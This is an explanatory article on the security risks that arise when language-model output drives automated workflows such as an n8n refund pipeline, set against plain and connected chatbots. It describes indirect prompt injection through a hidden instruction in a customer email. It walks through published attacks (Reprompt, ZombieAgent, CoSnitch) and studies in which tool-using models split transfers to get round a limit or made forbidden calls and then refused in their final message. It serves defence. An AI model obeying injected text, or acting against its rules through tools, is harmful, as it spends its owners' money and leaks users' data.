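# Security risks when language-model output becomes an executable workflow, compared with chatbots

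## What does it mean for a model's output to become an executable workflow?

A large language model produces text. In a chatbot, the person who asked reads the text and decides whether to act on it. Businesses increasingly put the same models inside automation software, where a program acts on the text, for example by sending an email, changing a row in a database, or moving money through a payment service. Low-code agent platforms, such as n8n, Langflow, Flowise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, let users build these automations by connecting ready-made steps, with little or no programming.

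Companies were already building software this way before language models, using process-automation tools in which trained staff arrange prefabricated blocks on a screen. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how many of these established platforms now also offer blocks that call a language model, for instance to draft replies to customers, summarise incoming messages or pass each message to the right employee. The platforms already had blocks that write to databases and send requests, and a model's text can now reach those blocks.

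### The parts of a workflow graph

The user draws a workflow graph on the screen, which is a stored set of steps, called nodes, and the connections between them. The platform runs the steps in order, following any branches and loops. n8n's *Key concept glossary* and OpenAI's *Node reference*, the documentation for a visual builder called Agent Builder, give much the same definition.

A run begins with a trigger, such as an incoming email, a submitted web form, a scheduled time or a webhook call (a request that another program sends to a web address set aside for the workflow). n8n's *Node types* distinguishes triggers from actions, which manipulate data or do something in an outside system. Some nodes work with one service, such as Gmail or Slack, while others do general tasks, such as testing a condition or sending a request to any API (the interface through which one program makes requests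 of another). A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the workflow, such as a payment, a database write or a sent message. Looking up an order has no side effect, but refunding it does, and stopping the run afterwards does not reverse the refund.

Most side effects need a login. The user saves a password, key or token on the platform once, as a stored credential, and nodes use it to log in to the outside service whenever they run. n8n encrypts these credentials in its database and lets only certain types of node read them. This protects the secret itself, but anyone who can cause the node to run with values they choose can still use the credential without seeing it.

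The platform stores the whole graph as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The file lists each node's type and settings, and the connections between nodes. Users can copy it, download it and import someone else's. n8n's *Export and import* warns that an exported file includes the names and IDs of credentials, and that a request node imported from a command-line tool may also contain authentication headers.

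To run a workflow, the platform starts at the trigger and passes each node's output to the next. The user sets a node's parameters, such as the address to call or the row to update, to fixed values or expressions. In n8n, expressions are snippets of JavaScript that pull in data from earlier nodes. According to n8n's *Understand execution order*, workflows created since version 1.0 finish one branch before starting another, in order from the top of the screen to the bottom. Dragging a node to a different height can therefore change which side effect happens first without changing any connections.

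None of this machinery depends on a language model. The platform handles a model's answer like any other node's output, passing it to the next node as it would a figure from the accounts system.

### A refund workflow

Suppose a small online shop wants to stop handling minor refunds by hand. It builds a workflow with six nodes.

1. A trigger node watches the support inbox and starts a run for each new email.
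2. A model reads the email and extracts an order number, an amount and a category, such as "damaged item" or "late delivery".
3. An IF node tests the result. If the category is "damaged item" and the amount is under $100, the run continues; otherwise the email waits for a member of staff.
4. An HTTP node calls the payment provider's refund API, using the shop's stored credential.
5. A database node marks the order as refunded.
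6. A chat node posts a message to the staff channel to report the refund.

A customer emails a shop to say that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and that it cost $38. The model returns three fields, the test passes, and the customer gets a refund before anyone at the shop reads the email.

Platforms supply all the pieces ready-made. For the second step, for example, n8n's *Information Extractor* covers a node that takes free text and returns structured fields. The user supplies the text, usually through an expression, and a schema, which is a description of the fields that should come back. In simplified form, the stored file for the fourth step and the connection leading to it might look like this:

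```json
{
  "nodes": [
    {
      "name": "Refund API",
      "type": "HTTP request",
      "parameters": {
        "order": "{{ $json.order }}",
        "amount": "{{ $json.amount }}"
      },
      "credentials": { "name": "Payments account", "id": "17" }
    }
  ],
  "connections": {
    "Damaged and under 100?": {
      "true": "Refund API",
      "false": "Leave for staff"
    }
  }
}
```

The parts in double braces are expressions. In place of an amount, the file has a reference to whatever value arrives from the earlier steps. Nothing in this node records that a model produced that value after reading a stranger's email. More generally, *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), which examined about 6,000 public n8n templates, treats the JSON as evidence of how someone designed a workflow, not as proof of how it behaves in a run.

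One of the templates they describe begins much like the refund workflow. It checks a Gmail account every fifteen minutes and has a model sort the messages into categories such as "High Priority" and "Finance/Billing" and write a suitable reply. It then saves the reply as a draft in the original thread. A person still has to send the draft, whereas the refund workflow has no equivalent step.

### Four routes from output to execution

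A model's output can determine what software does in four ways. They are easy to confuse because all of them involve a model and a set of tools, but they differ in what is already fixed when outside text arrives.

In one, the model writes the graph before it runs. The shop owner could type "refund damaged items under $100 automatically" into n8n Assistant, a chat-based agent that creates and edits workflows, and receive the six nodes. The model's output is the JSON file. n8n keeps new work as a draft that does not run in production until it is published, so someone could read it first. Once published, the graph handles every incoming email.

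A model can also write a plan of tool calls that runs immediately. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, LLMCompiler. In ReAct, the 2022 method they compared it with, the model requests one tool call, reads the result and reasons about it before requesting the next. LLMCompiler has the model write the plan first. Asked how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's, the planner lists two web searches and a calculation, with placeholders for the two numbers it does not yet have. A dispatcher, which can be simple queueing code with no model in it, sends off both searches at once, replaces the placeholders with the results and releases the calculation. Kim and colleagues wanted to reduce delay and cost, and on the benchmarks they chose, the system was up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct and up to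 6.7 times cheaper.

Some problems can't be fully planned in advance because the later steps depend on earlier results. For these, LLMCompiler returns the intermediate results to the planner, which writes a new set of tasks. Without this replanning, the text of a search result can change a value in the plan but cannot add a step. When LLMCompiler replans, the model reads that text just before choosing the next steps, so the text can influence which steps it adds.

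Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a similar product in current use. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes a Python script that calls the developer's tools as functions, with loops and conditions, and the script runs in an isolated container. To check whether twenty employees have kept to their budgets, one script makes all twenty lookups and returns only the people who overspent. The script pauses at each tool call, the developer's application carries out the call, and the script resumes with the result. The model does not read the intermediate results, which stay in the script, but they can still be a security risk. Anthropic warns developers that tool results are strings that may contain code, which could allow code injection if anything interprets or runs them.

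In the refund workflow, the model's output fills a node's parameters, since the refund request uses whatever order number and amount the extraction step returned. A person made the workflow's graph, and no model plans its calls. An ordinary expression is enough to pass the values into the request. For tools that belong to an agent, n8n's *Use AI for parameters* describes a more direct mechanism. The user clicks a button beside a field, or calls the `$fromAI` function with a key such as "email", and the model supplies the value. The key is a hint, not a reference to a stored value. Given "email", the model looks for an address in its context, in the other tools and in the input data, and fills in what it finds. The user can specify a type such as number, but the default is a string, which can hold any text.

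Finally, the model's output can pick a branch or a tool. The refund workflow does this too, because the category determines which branch the IF node takes. n8n's *Text Classifier* describes a dedicated node for such sorting, in which the user lists the categories and the model assigns each item to one of them. The model can only send an item down a path that someone has already built. An agent node gives the model far more freedom. According to n8n's *AI Agent*, the user connects a chat model and at least one tool, and the agent decides which of these tools to call to complete the task. The model also chooses the arguments for each call. n8n's *What agents do* adds that the agent runs several times within a single execution, for example once to call a tool and again afterwards.

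Suppose the shop replaced its IF node and HTTP node with an agent node that had a refund tool and an order-lookup tool. The graph would be shorter, but it would no longer show the condition for issuing a refund, because that condition would be a sentence in the agent's instructions.

| Route | What the model produces | When it takes effect | What is fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the graph | Nodes, settings and connections | On every run after publication | The node types and credentials on the platform |
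| Planning the calls | A list or script of tool calls | At once, for the task in hand | The tools on offer |
| Filling a parameter | A value, such as an amount | When the node runs | The graph and the node's purpose |
| Choosing a branch or tool | A category or a tool call | During the run | The branches drawn or the tools connected |

Real systems combine these forms. An agent node chooses a tool and fills in its parameters in the same output, and a graph that a model wrote earlier may contain an agent node that makes new choices when the graph runs.

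### How much of this is compilation?

People use the word "compile" loosely for all four routes. In ordinary computing, a compiler translates a program into another form before it runs and then plays no part in the run, whereas an interpreter works through the instructions during the run. So a fairly simple test for any of these systems is whether the model still determines what happens next once work has started.

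In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give a strict definition, in which the model generates the workflow once. Ordinary code then handles all branching, tool selection and error handling, and any remaining model calls are limited to narrow tasks in a format fixed in advance. Every generated piece must pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy before deployment. Their system completed 96% of 400 function-calling tasks (choosing the right function and filling in its arguments) without using the model at run time. Generation used 9,600 tokens (the units of text by which model use is measured), as many as calling the model at run time would use over about 17 transactions.

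The second half of their experiment is closer to the refund workflow. It used 5,680 invoices, many badly scanned, in hundreds of layouts, and the version they favoured still called a model to extract the fields. Trooskens and colleagues claim that their design effectively eliminates the prompt-based attack surface during execution. That claim fits the function-calling tasks but not the invoices, where a model still reads documents from outside. It would not fit the shop either, because something has to read each customer's email, even if the rest of the workflow is static.

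*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) similarly reports that some model use remains at run time in agents that operate websites. The agent generates a program and then runs it. Website content reached a model at run time in 11 of 627 executions. The programs call a model only for small interpretive tasks, such as classifying subjective reviews or summarising text.

Writing the graph resembles real compilation most closely, because one translation produces a stored result that runs many times. The resemblance ends if the graph contains an agent node. Planning the calls is more like translating a program moments before its only run, and Kim and colleagues did borrow a real compiler technique, the search for instructions that can run in parallel. Filling a parameter supplies input rather than compiling anything. A classifier that picks between two drawn branches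 also supplies input, which any compiled program might test with an "if". An agent node is the opposite of compilation, and Trooskens and colleagues make the same point when they describe the usual agent frameworks as treating the model as a runtime interpreter.

Even the closest case lacks the guarantee that a correct compiler gives. The compiler preserves the meaning defined by the programming language, but an English request has no such definition, and the same request may not produce the same graph twice. Trooskens and colleagues cite work in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even with its randomness setting at zero. The compulsory checks in their definition have to replace the compiler's guarantee.

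### Plain and connected chatbots

A plain chatbot only returns text to the person who asked. A wrong or malicious answer can cause harm only if the reader believes it, clicks on it or copies it somewhere. A connected chatbot can also read the user's accounts, such as email or a calendar, and call tools, so it can cause side effects directly.

A connected chatbot can use the same four routes as a workflow, so the routes alone do not set the two apart. The chatbot picks tools and fills in their arguments, and if a developer gives it programmatic tool calling, it can write and run whole scripts. People also ask n8n Assistant for new graphs through a chat window. Comparing a workflow only with a plain chatbot would therefore exaggerate the difference.

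Chatbots and workflows differ more clearly in what starts a run and whose credentials it uses. A connected chatbot usually acts for the person in the conversation, using that person's accounts. The refund workflow starts when a stranger sends an email, and it acts with the shop's credential. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a workflow "agentic" when it invokes a language-model agent during execution, and notes that such workflows inherit their triggers, identities, permissions and credentials from the platform. By that definition the shop's six-node workflow is not quite agentic, because its model has no tools to call, but it inherits the same permissions.

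### Trust boundaries, attack surface and prompt injection

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, so it needs a check. The shop's inbox is one, because anybody can write to it but only the shop should be able to issue refunds. Another is between the extraction step and the refund API, where a model's text becomes a refund amount.

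A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something in, take something out or cause an action. Counting these points isn't enough to assess risk. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a method for auditing agents, treats a reported weakness as a real risk only if it is reachable from an external entry point and can propagate through the workflow to a security-critical operation despite the guardrails. For the shop, a flaw in how the database node handles odd characters matters a great deal if text from an email can reach that node, and much less if the node only ever receives order numbers that the shop's own system generated.

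Prompt injection exploits the fact that a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one body of text, and may follow an instruction it finds in the material. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction, for example to make a chatbot ignore its developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides the instruction in content that the model reads while working. In the refund workflow, the user is the shop, and the customer only writes a document that the model processes. A hostile sentence in a customer's email is therefore an indirect injection, even though the customer typed it and sent it straight to the inbox.

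Fendley and colleagues assume, roughly, an attacker who does not belong to the organisation and cannot run, edit or approve its workflows, but can do what any member of the public can, such as send an email, submit a form or open an issue on a public code repository. They also allow for workflows that only an insider can start, where the attacker plants the content and waits for an employee to start the run that reads it. In the refund workflow, the attacker does not have to wait for an employee, because the email itself triggers the run.

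## What does such a workflow expose that a chatbot does not?

A hostile email can reach a chatbot as easily as a workflow. Its effect depends on who started the run, whose login the software uses, and whether a person sees the model's answer before anything acts on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The table compares the shop's refund workflow with the two kinds of chatbot.

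| | Plain chatbot | Connected chatbot | Refund workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply input? | The person in the conversation | That person, and anyone whose email, file or web page the chatbot reads | Anyone who can write to the support inbox |
| Whose authority does it use? | Nobody's | The user's, through linked accounts | The shop's, through a stored credential |
| Where does output go? | To the screen | To the screen, to tools and into memory | To the next node, then to the payment provider and the database |
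| Does anyone watch? | Yes, the reader | The user is usually there, but may not see every tool call | Nobody, until the staff message after the refund |
| What persists? | The chat history | History, memories and any changes in the accounts | The refund, the database entry and the published graph |
| Can harm be undone? | Yes, if nobody has acted on the answer | Sometimes, but leaked data stays leaked | The entry can; the refund may not come back |

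### From input to undoing the harm

Other people's text reaches a plain chatbot only if the user pastes it in. The usual attacker is the user, who might try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Natanzi and Tang distinguish this person from an "external-content adversary", who controls an email, ticket or web page that a model may read later. A connected chatbot faces both kinds of attacker. In the refund workflow, the email is also the trigger, so an outsider decides when the shop's software runs as well as what it reads.

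A plain chatbot has no login to misuse, and a connected one can reach only its user's accounts, but the workflow's payment credential covers every order the shop has taken. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a paper on software for controlling agents, lists this among the main threats to agents that use tools. Connected chatbots and workflows can both become confused deputies. The shop's workflow is designed to use the company's authority for strangers, so the risk is that it will do so for strangers who don't qualify.

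Where the output goes also affects whether anyone sees a warning. A chatbot's reply can include a warning that an email looks suspicious, and the user will probably read it. The extraction step in the refund workflow returns only its three fields, so it cannot include a warning unless the shop adds a field for one.

The user of a connected chatbot is present when the work begins, but this may protect them less than it seems. In August 2026 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of language models, described an experiment Anthropic had published on its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refund workflow lacks even this check, because it runs without anyone's approval.

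An attack can last longer in a chatbot than in the workflow. Many chatbots now have a memory, which stores notes about the user for later conversations, and a malicious note can stay there for months. The model in the refund workflow starts each run with a new email and keeps nothing from the last one. But the graph stays the same between runs, so a weakness that let one malicious email through is still there for the next.

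Harm from an executed workflow can be harder to undo than harm from a chatbot. A reader can ignore a bad answer, and a user who finds a planted memory can delete it. The shop can correct its database, but it has to persuade the customer to return the money. Jin and colleagues class deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing as irreversible side effects for the same reason.

### The same email in both systems

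Suppose a customer buys a $95 coffee machine and it arrives a week late. The shop sends complaints about late delivery to an employee, who usually offers a voucher. The customer emails a truthful complaint but adds a hidden instruction for any software reading the email to file it under "damaged item".

An employee pastes the email into a plain chatbot and asks for a summary and a category. The model may well ignore the hidden line, but if it obeys, its answer reports a damaged machine and suggests a $95 refund. The employee still has the original email open, and the visible part mentions no damage, so the attack fails if she compares the two. In a hurry, she may skip that check, open the payment page and issue the refund herself. Even then, the shop loses money only because someone with the authority to spend it decided to issue the refund.

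The customer sends the email to the support inbox at two in the morning. The trigger node starts a run, and the extraction step returns the order number, $95 and "damaged item". The IF node checks the category and amount against the shop's rule, and both pass. The HTTP node sends the refund request with the shop's credential, the payment provider carries it out, and the database node marks the order as refunded. When the staff arrive, they find a message reporting a routine refund for a damaged item. To discover the mistake, someone would have to open the original email and notice that it never mentioned damage. Checking the refund against the database wouldn't reveal it, because the workflow has already updated the database to match.

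The customer could have got the same result by falsely writing, in visible text, that the machine arrived broken, because no node requires a photograph. For this workflow, prompt injection adds little to the risk of ordinary refund fraud, and much of the exposure comes from paying refunds without checking the claims in the email. The injection would matter more if the shop used the model to judge whether a complaint was believable, because the hidden text could then manipulate that judgment.

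The fixed graph also limits the damage. The email can't make this workflow send out the customer list, because no node reads the list and no node sends email. It also can't get a refund of $100 or more through the IF node, whatever the model returns. A chatbot with access to the owner's whole mailbox and a refund tool could do more harm in a single conversation. The agent-node version would be closer to that chatbot, because its $100 limit would be a sentence in the instructions, which the email could lead the model to ignore.

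### Repeated attempts on an unattended trigger

An attack that usually fails can still be worth trying if trying is cheap. As an illustration, not a measurement, suppose that each hostile email succeeds 1% of the time and that the attempts are independent. All 100 emails fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

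1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

With 300 emails it would be about 95%. Willison makes the same point when he calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through.

The same formula applies to a chatbot, but the attacker can't control how often the model reads the hostile text, because someone has to open the chat and ask for something first. That person may also become suspicious after several odd answers. With an inbox trigger, the attacker can send 100 emails in an afternoon, and each one starts a run.

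Neither assumption would hold exactly. The same email sent to the same model a hundred times will get similar results, so an attacker who never changes the wording would have less than a 63% chance of success. An attacker who does change it may have a better chance, because they can see which emails produced a refund and base the next one on those.

The 1% may also be too high for the best-defended systems. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios against its coding agent, and Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in "auto mode", in which software decides which actions to allow. The result is impressive, although Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%, and at that rate at least one of 100 attempts would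 succeed about a third of the time. The agent also had its vendor's own protections, which a shop doesn't get just by putting the same model in an n8n node.

### How much connected chatbots share

Much of the table's last column now also describes connected chatbots, so one could object that workflows don't need separate treatment. Two disclosures from January 2026 show how far that objection holds.

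The security company Varonis found the first in Microsoft's Copilot Personal, and Underhill (2026) reported it on 14 January in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the user only had to click a link to Microsoft's own website. The link carried a prompt, which Copilot treated as if the user had typed it, and the attacker's server then supplied further instructions one at a time. Copilot could reveal the user's name and location, a summary of their last conversation and details of the files they had opened that day. The attack worked without connected accounts, and the leak continued after the user closed the Copilot tab. Microsoft patched the flaw, which did not affect its business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

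ZombieAgent, a group of flaws in ChatGPT, reached further. The security company Radware (2026) announced the flaws on 8 January, about three weeks after OpenAI had fixed them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how a hostile email could make ChatGPT send out private data from connected services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as from the user's past chats and memories. The data left through OpenAI's servers, so the user had no chance to notice and intervene. In another version, the user shared a file containing hostile text. ChatGPT then stored the attacker's instructions in its memory and carried them out before answering every later message, even in new chats. Radware told OpenAI that an improved version of the attack worked every time, so the 1% in the illustration may understate the risk.

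The email attack needed the user to ask ChatGPT for something involving Gmail, although Radware calls it "zero-click". The file attack needed the user to share the file, and Reprompt needed the user to click. Nobody could be expected to see these ordinary actions as risky. But the attacks work only when someone uses the chatbot, whereas the refund workflow runs even while the shop is shut.

Memory weakens this distinction. After ZombieAgent had changed ChatGPT's memory, the user's own messages acted as a trigger, so the attacker did not need to trick the user again. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a later flaw in Copilot, in which one click on a link was enough to run a prompt with access to the user's connected mail, files and calendar, without any further request. A hostile web page could also plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory, but only if the user asked Copilot to summarise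 the page. Microsoft released fixes in August 2026, and Varonis had seen no sign that attackers had used the flaw.

The objection is largely right about what an attacker can reach, since a connected chatbot may well hold more private information than a small workflow. But the workflow's owner has deliberately removed the person, and repairs are harder to organise. OpenAI and Microsoft could fix ZombieAgent and Reprompt centrally because they run the products. If the shop has connected a public inbox to its payment account, no vendor's patch will undo that connection.

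### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for systems of this kind. An attacker can steal data if a system combines

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, and
- a way to communicate externally.

An injected instruction gets the model to collect the private data, and the external channel sends it to the attacker. Loading an image or visiting a web address can serve as that channel, since the address can contain the stolen text. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel rather than by making the model better at recognising hostile instructions.

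Even an ordinary chatbot can meet all three conditions. In July 2026 Willison pointed out that regular Claude chat has private data in its memories of past conversations and a tool that fetches web pages. That tool can bring in hostile text and carry data out. Anthropic had restricted which addresses the tool could visit, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a gap in the rules and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

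The same test works for a workflow, although different nodes may meet the three conditions. Suppose the shop adds a step that looks up the customer's past orders and another that uses a model to write a reply from them, which the workflow sends automatically. The hostile email is the untrusted content, the order history is private, and the reply goes to the email's sender. If the lookup can return another customer's orders, the shop has a data leak. The owner has to consider the complete path because no single node looks dangerous.

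The original six-node workflow easily passes the trifecta test. Its model reads one email, which the sender already knows, and the sender gets nothing back except a refund. The shop can still lose $95 on each false refund. Willison presents the trifecta as a test for data theft, so it leaves out harmful writes that leak nothing, such as a false refund, a deleted record, a changed delivery address or a cancelled order. A later rule from Meta, quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, covers these writes by counting the power to change state alongside external communication.

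Harmful writes can also happen in chatbots. As part of ZombieAgent, Radware altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory so that the user would get misleading health advice, a harm that didn't require any data to leave. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to eligible personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests to stop the last stage of data theft. In a description quoted by Willison, OpenAI warns that an injected instruction could still affect a response's behaviour or accuracy. Willison welcomes the feature because it blocks outgoing data with fixed rules, without relying on another model's judgement. It would not protect the refund workflow, because the damaging request goes to the payment provider, the one address the workflow must be able to reach.

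### Experiments with and without tools

An experimenter could measure what the workflow itself adds by giving one model the same hostile emails in two settings and counting the refunds issued in each. In one setting, a person would read the model's answers in a chat window. In the other, the answers would feed a stored workflow that starts automatically. The available experiments from 2025 and 2026 instead test what happens when a model gets tools, which is a related but narrower question.

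*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The study used a simulated bank, with no attacker, that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, received the same requests and rules under three conditions: with no tools, with a transfer tool that let forbidden payments through, and with one that blocked them. Some requests were plain, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, involved arithmetic, claimed administrative authority or pleaded an emergency.

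Without tools, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules, but with them it made or attempted forbidden transfers in response to 63% of plain requests and 85% of those presented as internal adjustments. In one example, it refused a request to move $2,000 in the chat version, citing the limit, but with a working tool it made two transfers of $1,000, which the rules also forbade.

Mistral's results were more mixed. With tools, it broke no rules on plain requests but broke them in 76% of the internal adjustments. In emergencies, 18% of its answers without tools broke the rules, and it broke them at the same rate with tools. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but the paper's figures for Mistral contradict this.

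The comparison also has a built-in weakness. A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer even if it agrees to, so Yu and colleagues are comparing words in one condition with actions in the other. The results still give a shop good reason not to rely on how a model answers in a chat window. But the shop cannot apply the measured rates to its own workflow, because they come from two older models and one artificial banking task, with requests designed to stress the models.

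Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated jobs such as handling patient records and legal files. They looked for runs in which a model refused a request in its final message after already making a forbidden tool call. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs (about 5%). When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

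A chatbot user would at least see the refusal and might wonder what had happened. In a workflow, the call has already taken effect, and the refusal may go to a node that ignores it. But Cartagena and Teixeira count any attempt as a failure, though they accept that some calls may have been exploratory. All their models had tools, so the experiment can't show how often the same models would have refused in an ordinary chat.

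For that comparison, Cartagena and Teixeira cite Kumar and colleagues, who found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that it had refused in chat. The harmful requests came from the user, so this result doesn't measure the risk from a stranger whose email reaches someone else's software. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) studies when a model decides to fetch a web page and leaves messaging, payment and code-execution tools to future work.

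The argument that an unattended workflow adds risk beyond that of its tools is therefore based on the workflow's design. The inbox is public, the credential belongs to the shop, and the refund goes out before anyone reads the email. An owner can confirm this from the workflow graph, but no one has yet measured how much more often attacks succeed as a result.

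## How often does model output reach an outside action without a person in between?

Tang and colleagues appear to have made the only large count of how often workflows let a model's output reach an outside service without human approval. They studied n8n's public templates, ready-made workflows that users share for others to copy. In 4,268 of 6,003 templates, a model's output could travel along the drawn connections to a node that works with an outside service. They detected a human approval step along the way in only 167 of those 4,268, or about 3.9%.

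That percentage depends heavily on what they counted as an action, an approval and a path.

### How the count worked

Tang and colleagues began with templates that contain at least one model component, such as an agent node, a chat model or an HTTP request to a known model provider. They dropped disconnected templates and those with fewer than two working nodes, but kept short ones, such as a webhook connected to a model and then to an email step. They also removed duplicates, including near-copies with the same structure and similar settings. The remaining 6,003 templates contained 142,181 nodes, about a quarter of which were sticky notes and other items that do nothing when the workflow runs.

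A second model, from DeepSeek, labelled the main task in each template, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 192 of 200 cases. Writing text was the most common task, at 31%. Extracting information, the model's job in the refund workflow, came next at 18%.

The researchers built two graphs from the files. The execution graph holds the ordinary connections that carry data from one node to the next, and the dependency graph holds the links that attach a chat model, a memory or a tool to an agent. Without this separation, the link between an agent and its chat model would look like a step in the run.

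They then assigned roles to nodes. An external action is any node that may interact with an outside service or produce side effects. Control nodes include IF and Switch nodes, parsers (which turn the model's text into structured fields) and guardrails. They classified a node as human control only if there was strong evidence, such as an approval-related node type or the phrase "wait for approval". Words such as "review" and "manual" were not enough, because they often describe the task rather than a person's part in it.

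A program followed the connections forward from every model node for up to six hops, where one hop is a move from one node to the next. In the refund workflow, it would go from the extraction step to the IF node and then to the refund request, which is an external action two hops away.

Each template received one label, even if it had several paths. A template counted as human-gated if any path to an action passed through a human-control node. If none did but at least one passed through a control node, it counted as logic-gated. Only templates with neither kind of path could count as direct.

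| Between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share of all 6,003 | Share of the 4,268 with a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, parsing or validation nodes | 2,509 | 41.80% | 58.8% |
| No detected check or approval | 1,592 | 26.52% | 37.3% |
| A human approval step | 167 | 2.78% | 3.9% |
| No path found | 1,363 | 22.71% | – |
| No traceable model node | 372 | 6.20% | – |

Tang and colleagues report the shares of all 6,003 templates. The last column follows from their counts:

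2,509 + 1,592 + 167 = 4,268, and 167 ÷ 4,268 ≈ 3.9%.

This is the more useful figure for security, because a template with no outside action has nothing for a person to approve.

The researchers checked 200 templates by hand and concluded that the program had captured the paths correctly, but they give no error rate. The program could easily have missed some approvals, because not every node that asks for approval has "approval" in its type or name. According to n8n's *Production AI Playbook Human Oversight*, an ordinary Slack, Gmail or Microsoft Teams node can ask for approval if the user sets it to send a message and wait for a response. Even if the program had missed as many templates with human approval as it found, the share would still be under 8%.

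Some approval features are also fairly new, so older templates could not have used them. n8n added approvals in its chat node in version 2.5 and approvals before an agent's tool calls in version 2.6, according to its *New human-in-the-loop capabilities add fine-grained control*.

### What "logic-gated" and "human-gated" cover

The refund workflow would count as logic-gated, because an IF node stands between the model and the payment provider. The refund for the late coffee machine still went through, since the IF node tested a category that was determined by the hostile email. A parser may check even less. It can confirm that the amount is a number, but not that the customer is owed the money. Some Switch nodes only route a message to Slack or email, so every branch ends in an action.

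Other logic checks, such as the shop's $100 limit, restrict an attacker. The 2,509 logic-gated templates include both these checks and nodes that only tidy up the model's output, and the published totals do not separate the two.

One of the study's two case studies is more carefully designed than most. *Automated Invoice Payment Tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB*, by Han, describes a workflow that starts when someone uploads an invoice or receipt to Slack. Software turns the image into text, and a model extracts fields such as the vendor and the amount due. A code node then repairs the model's formatting and standardizes the numbers. The workflow checks for duplicates, compares the invoice with records in a Notion database, and chooses an action, such as creating a record or marking an invoice as paid. Currency mismatches, overpayments and ambiguous cases go to a person in Slack.

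Tang and colleagues point out that these checks catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent data but do not fully compare the extracted fields with the original invoice. Suppose the model reads the total on a new supplier's invoice as $8,100 instead of $1,800. The checks could miss the error because the number is well formed and the database has no earlier record that conflicts with it. The workflow only keeps records, but an employee might later pay the wrong amount based on that entry.

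Han's template also shows why giving each template only one label can mislead. If the program recognised the Slack step as an approval, it would count the whole template as human-gated, although clear cases may never reach a person. If it did not, it would count the template as logic-gated, and the statistics would omit the person who handles the doubtful cases.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter test that would avoid this problem. The owner names the sensitive tools, and every path from the start of the graph to one of those tools must pass through a human node. A program checks this by removing all the human nodes and looking for any sensitive tool it can still reach. If the shop required a manager's approval for refunds over $50, its workflow would count as human-gated in the n8n study. It would fail the stricter test because the refund request could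 still be reached through the branch for smaller amounts.

The shop might be happy to pay small refunds automatically, but it would need to know that the branch existed, and a single label doesn't show it. For the same reason, at most 167 of the templates with detected approvals could pass the stricter test. At least 1,592 templates contain a direct path, and the true number may be higher because a template labelled logic-gated or human-gated can also contain one.

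In the study's other case, a person always decides whether to publish the model's output. Sarvia's *Production AI Playbook* presents a teaching template in which a model improves a submitted text and a reviewer approves or rejects it on Slack or by email. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. Whoever builds the workflow has to add this escalation, because n8n resumes the workflow without any approval data when the waiting time runs out.

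### Error handling does not fill the gap

Tang and colleagues also looked for settings and nodes that handle errors, and found that 1,829 templates had at least one. They traced the graph backwards from each error handler, and linked the handler to a model's output if they reached a model before a tool or another error handler. They found such a link in 684 templates, or 11.4% of all those studied.

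Most of the 5,383 error handlers across all the templates were simple settings on a node, such as retrying after a failure or continuing despite an error. Only 111 were nodes that stop a run with an error.

These mechanisms help when a service is down or a model returns broken JSON. They would not have stopped the coffee machine refund, because nothing in that run failed. A workflow could therefore be one of the 684 and still pay out on a false claim. Continuing after an error can even let a bad payment through, if the node that failed was supposed to block it.

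### Actions that matter and actions the search missed

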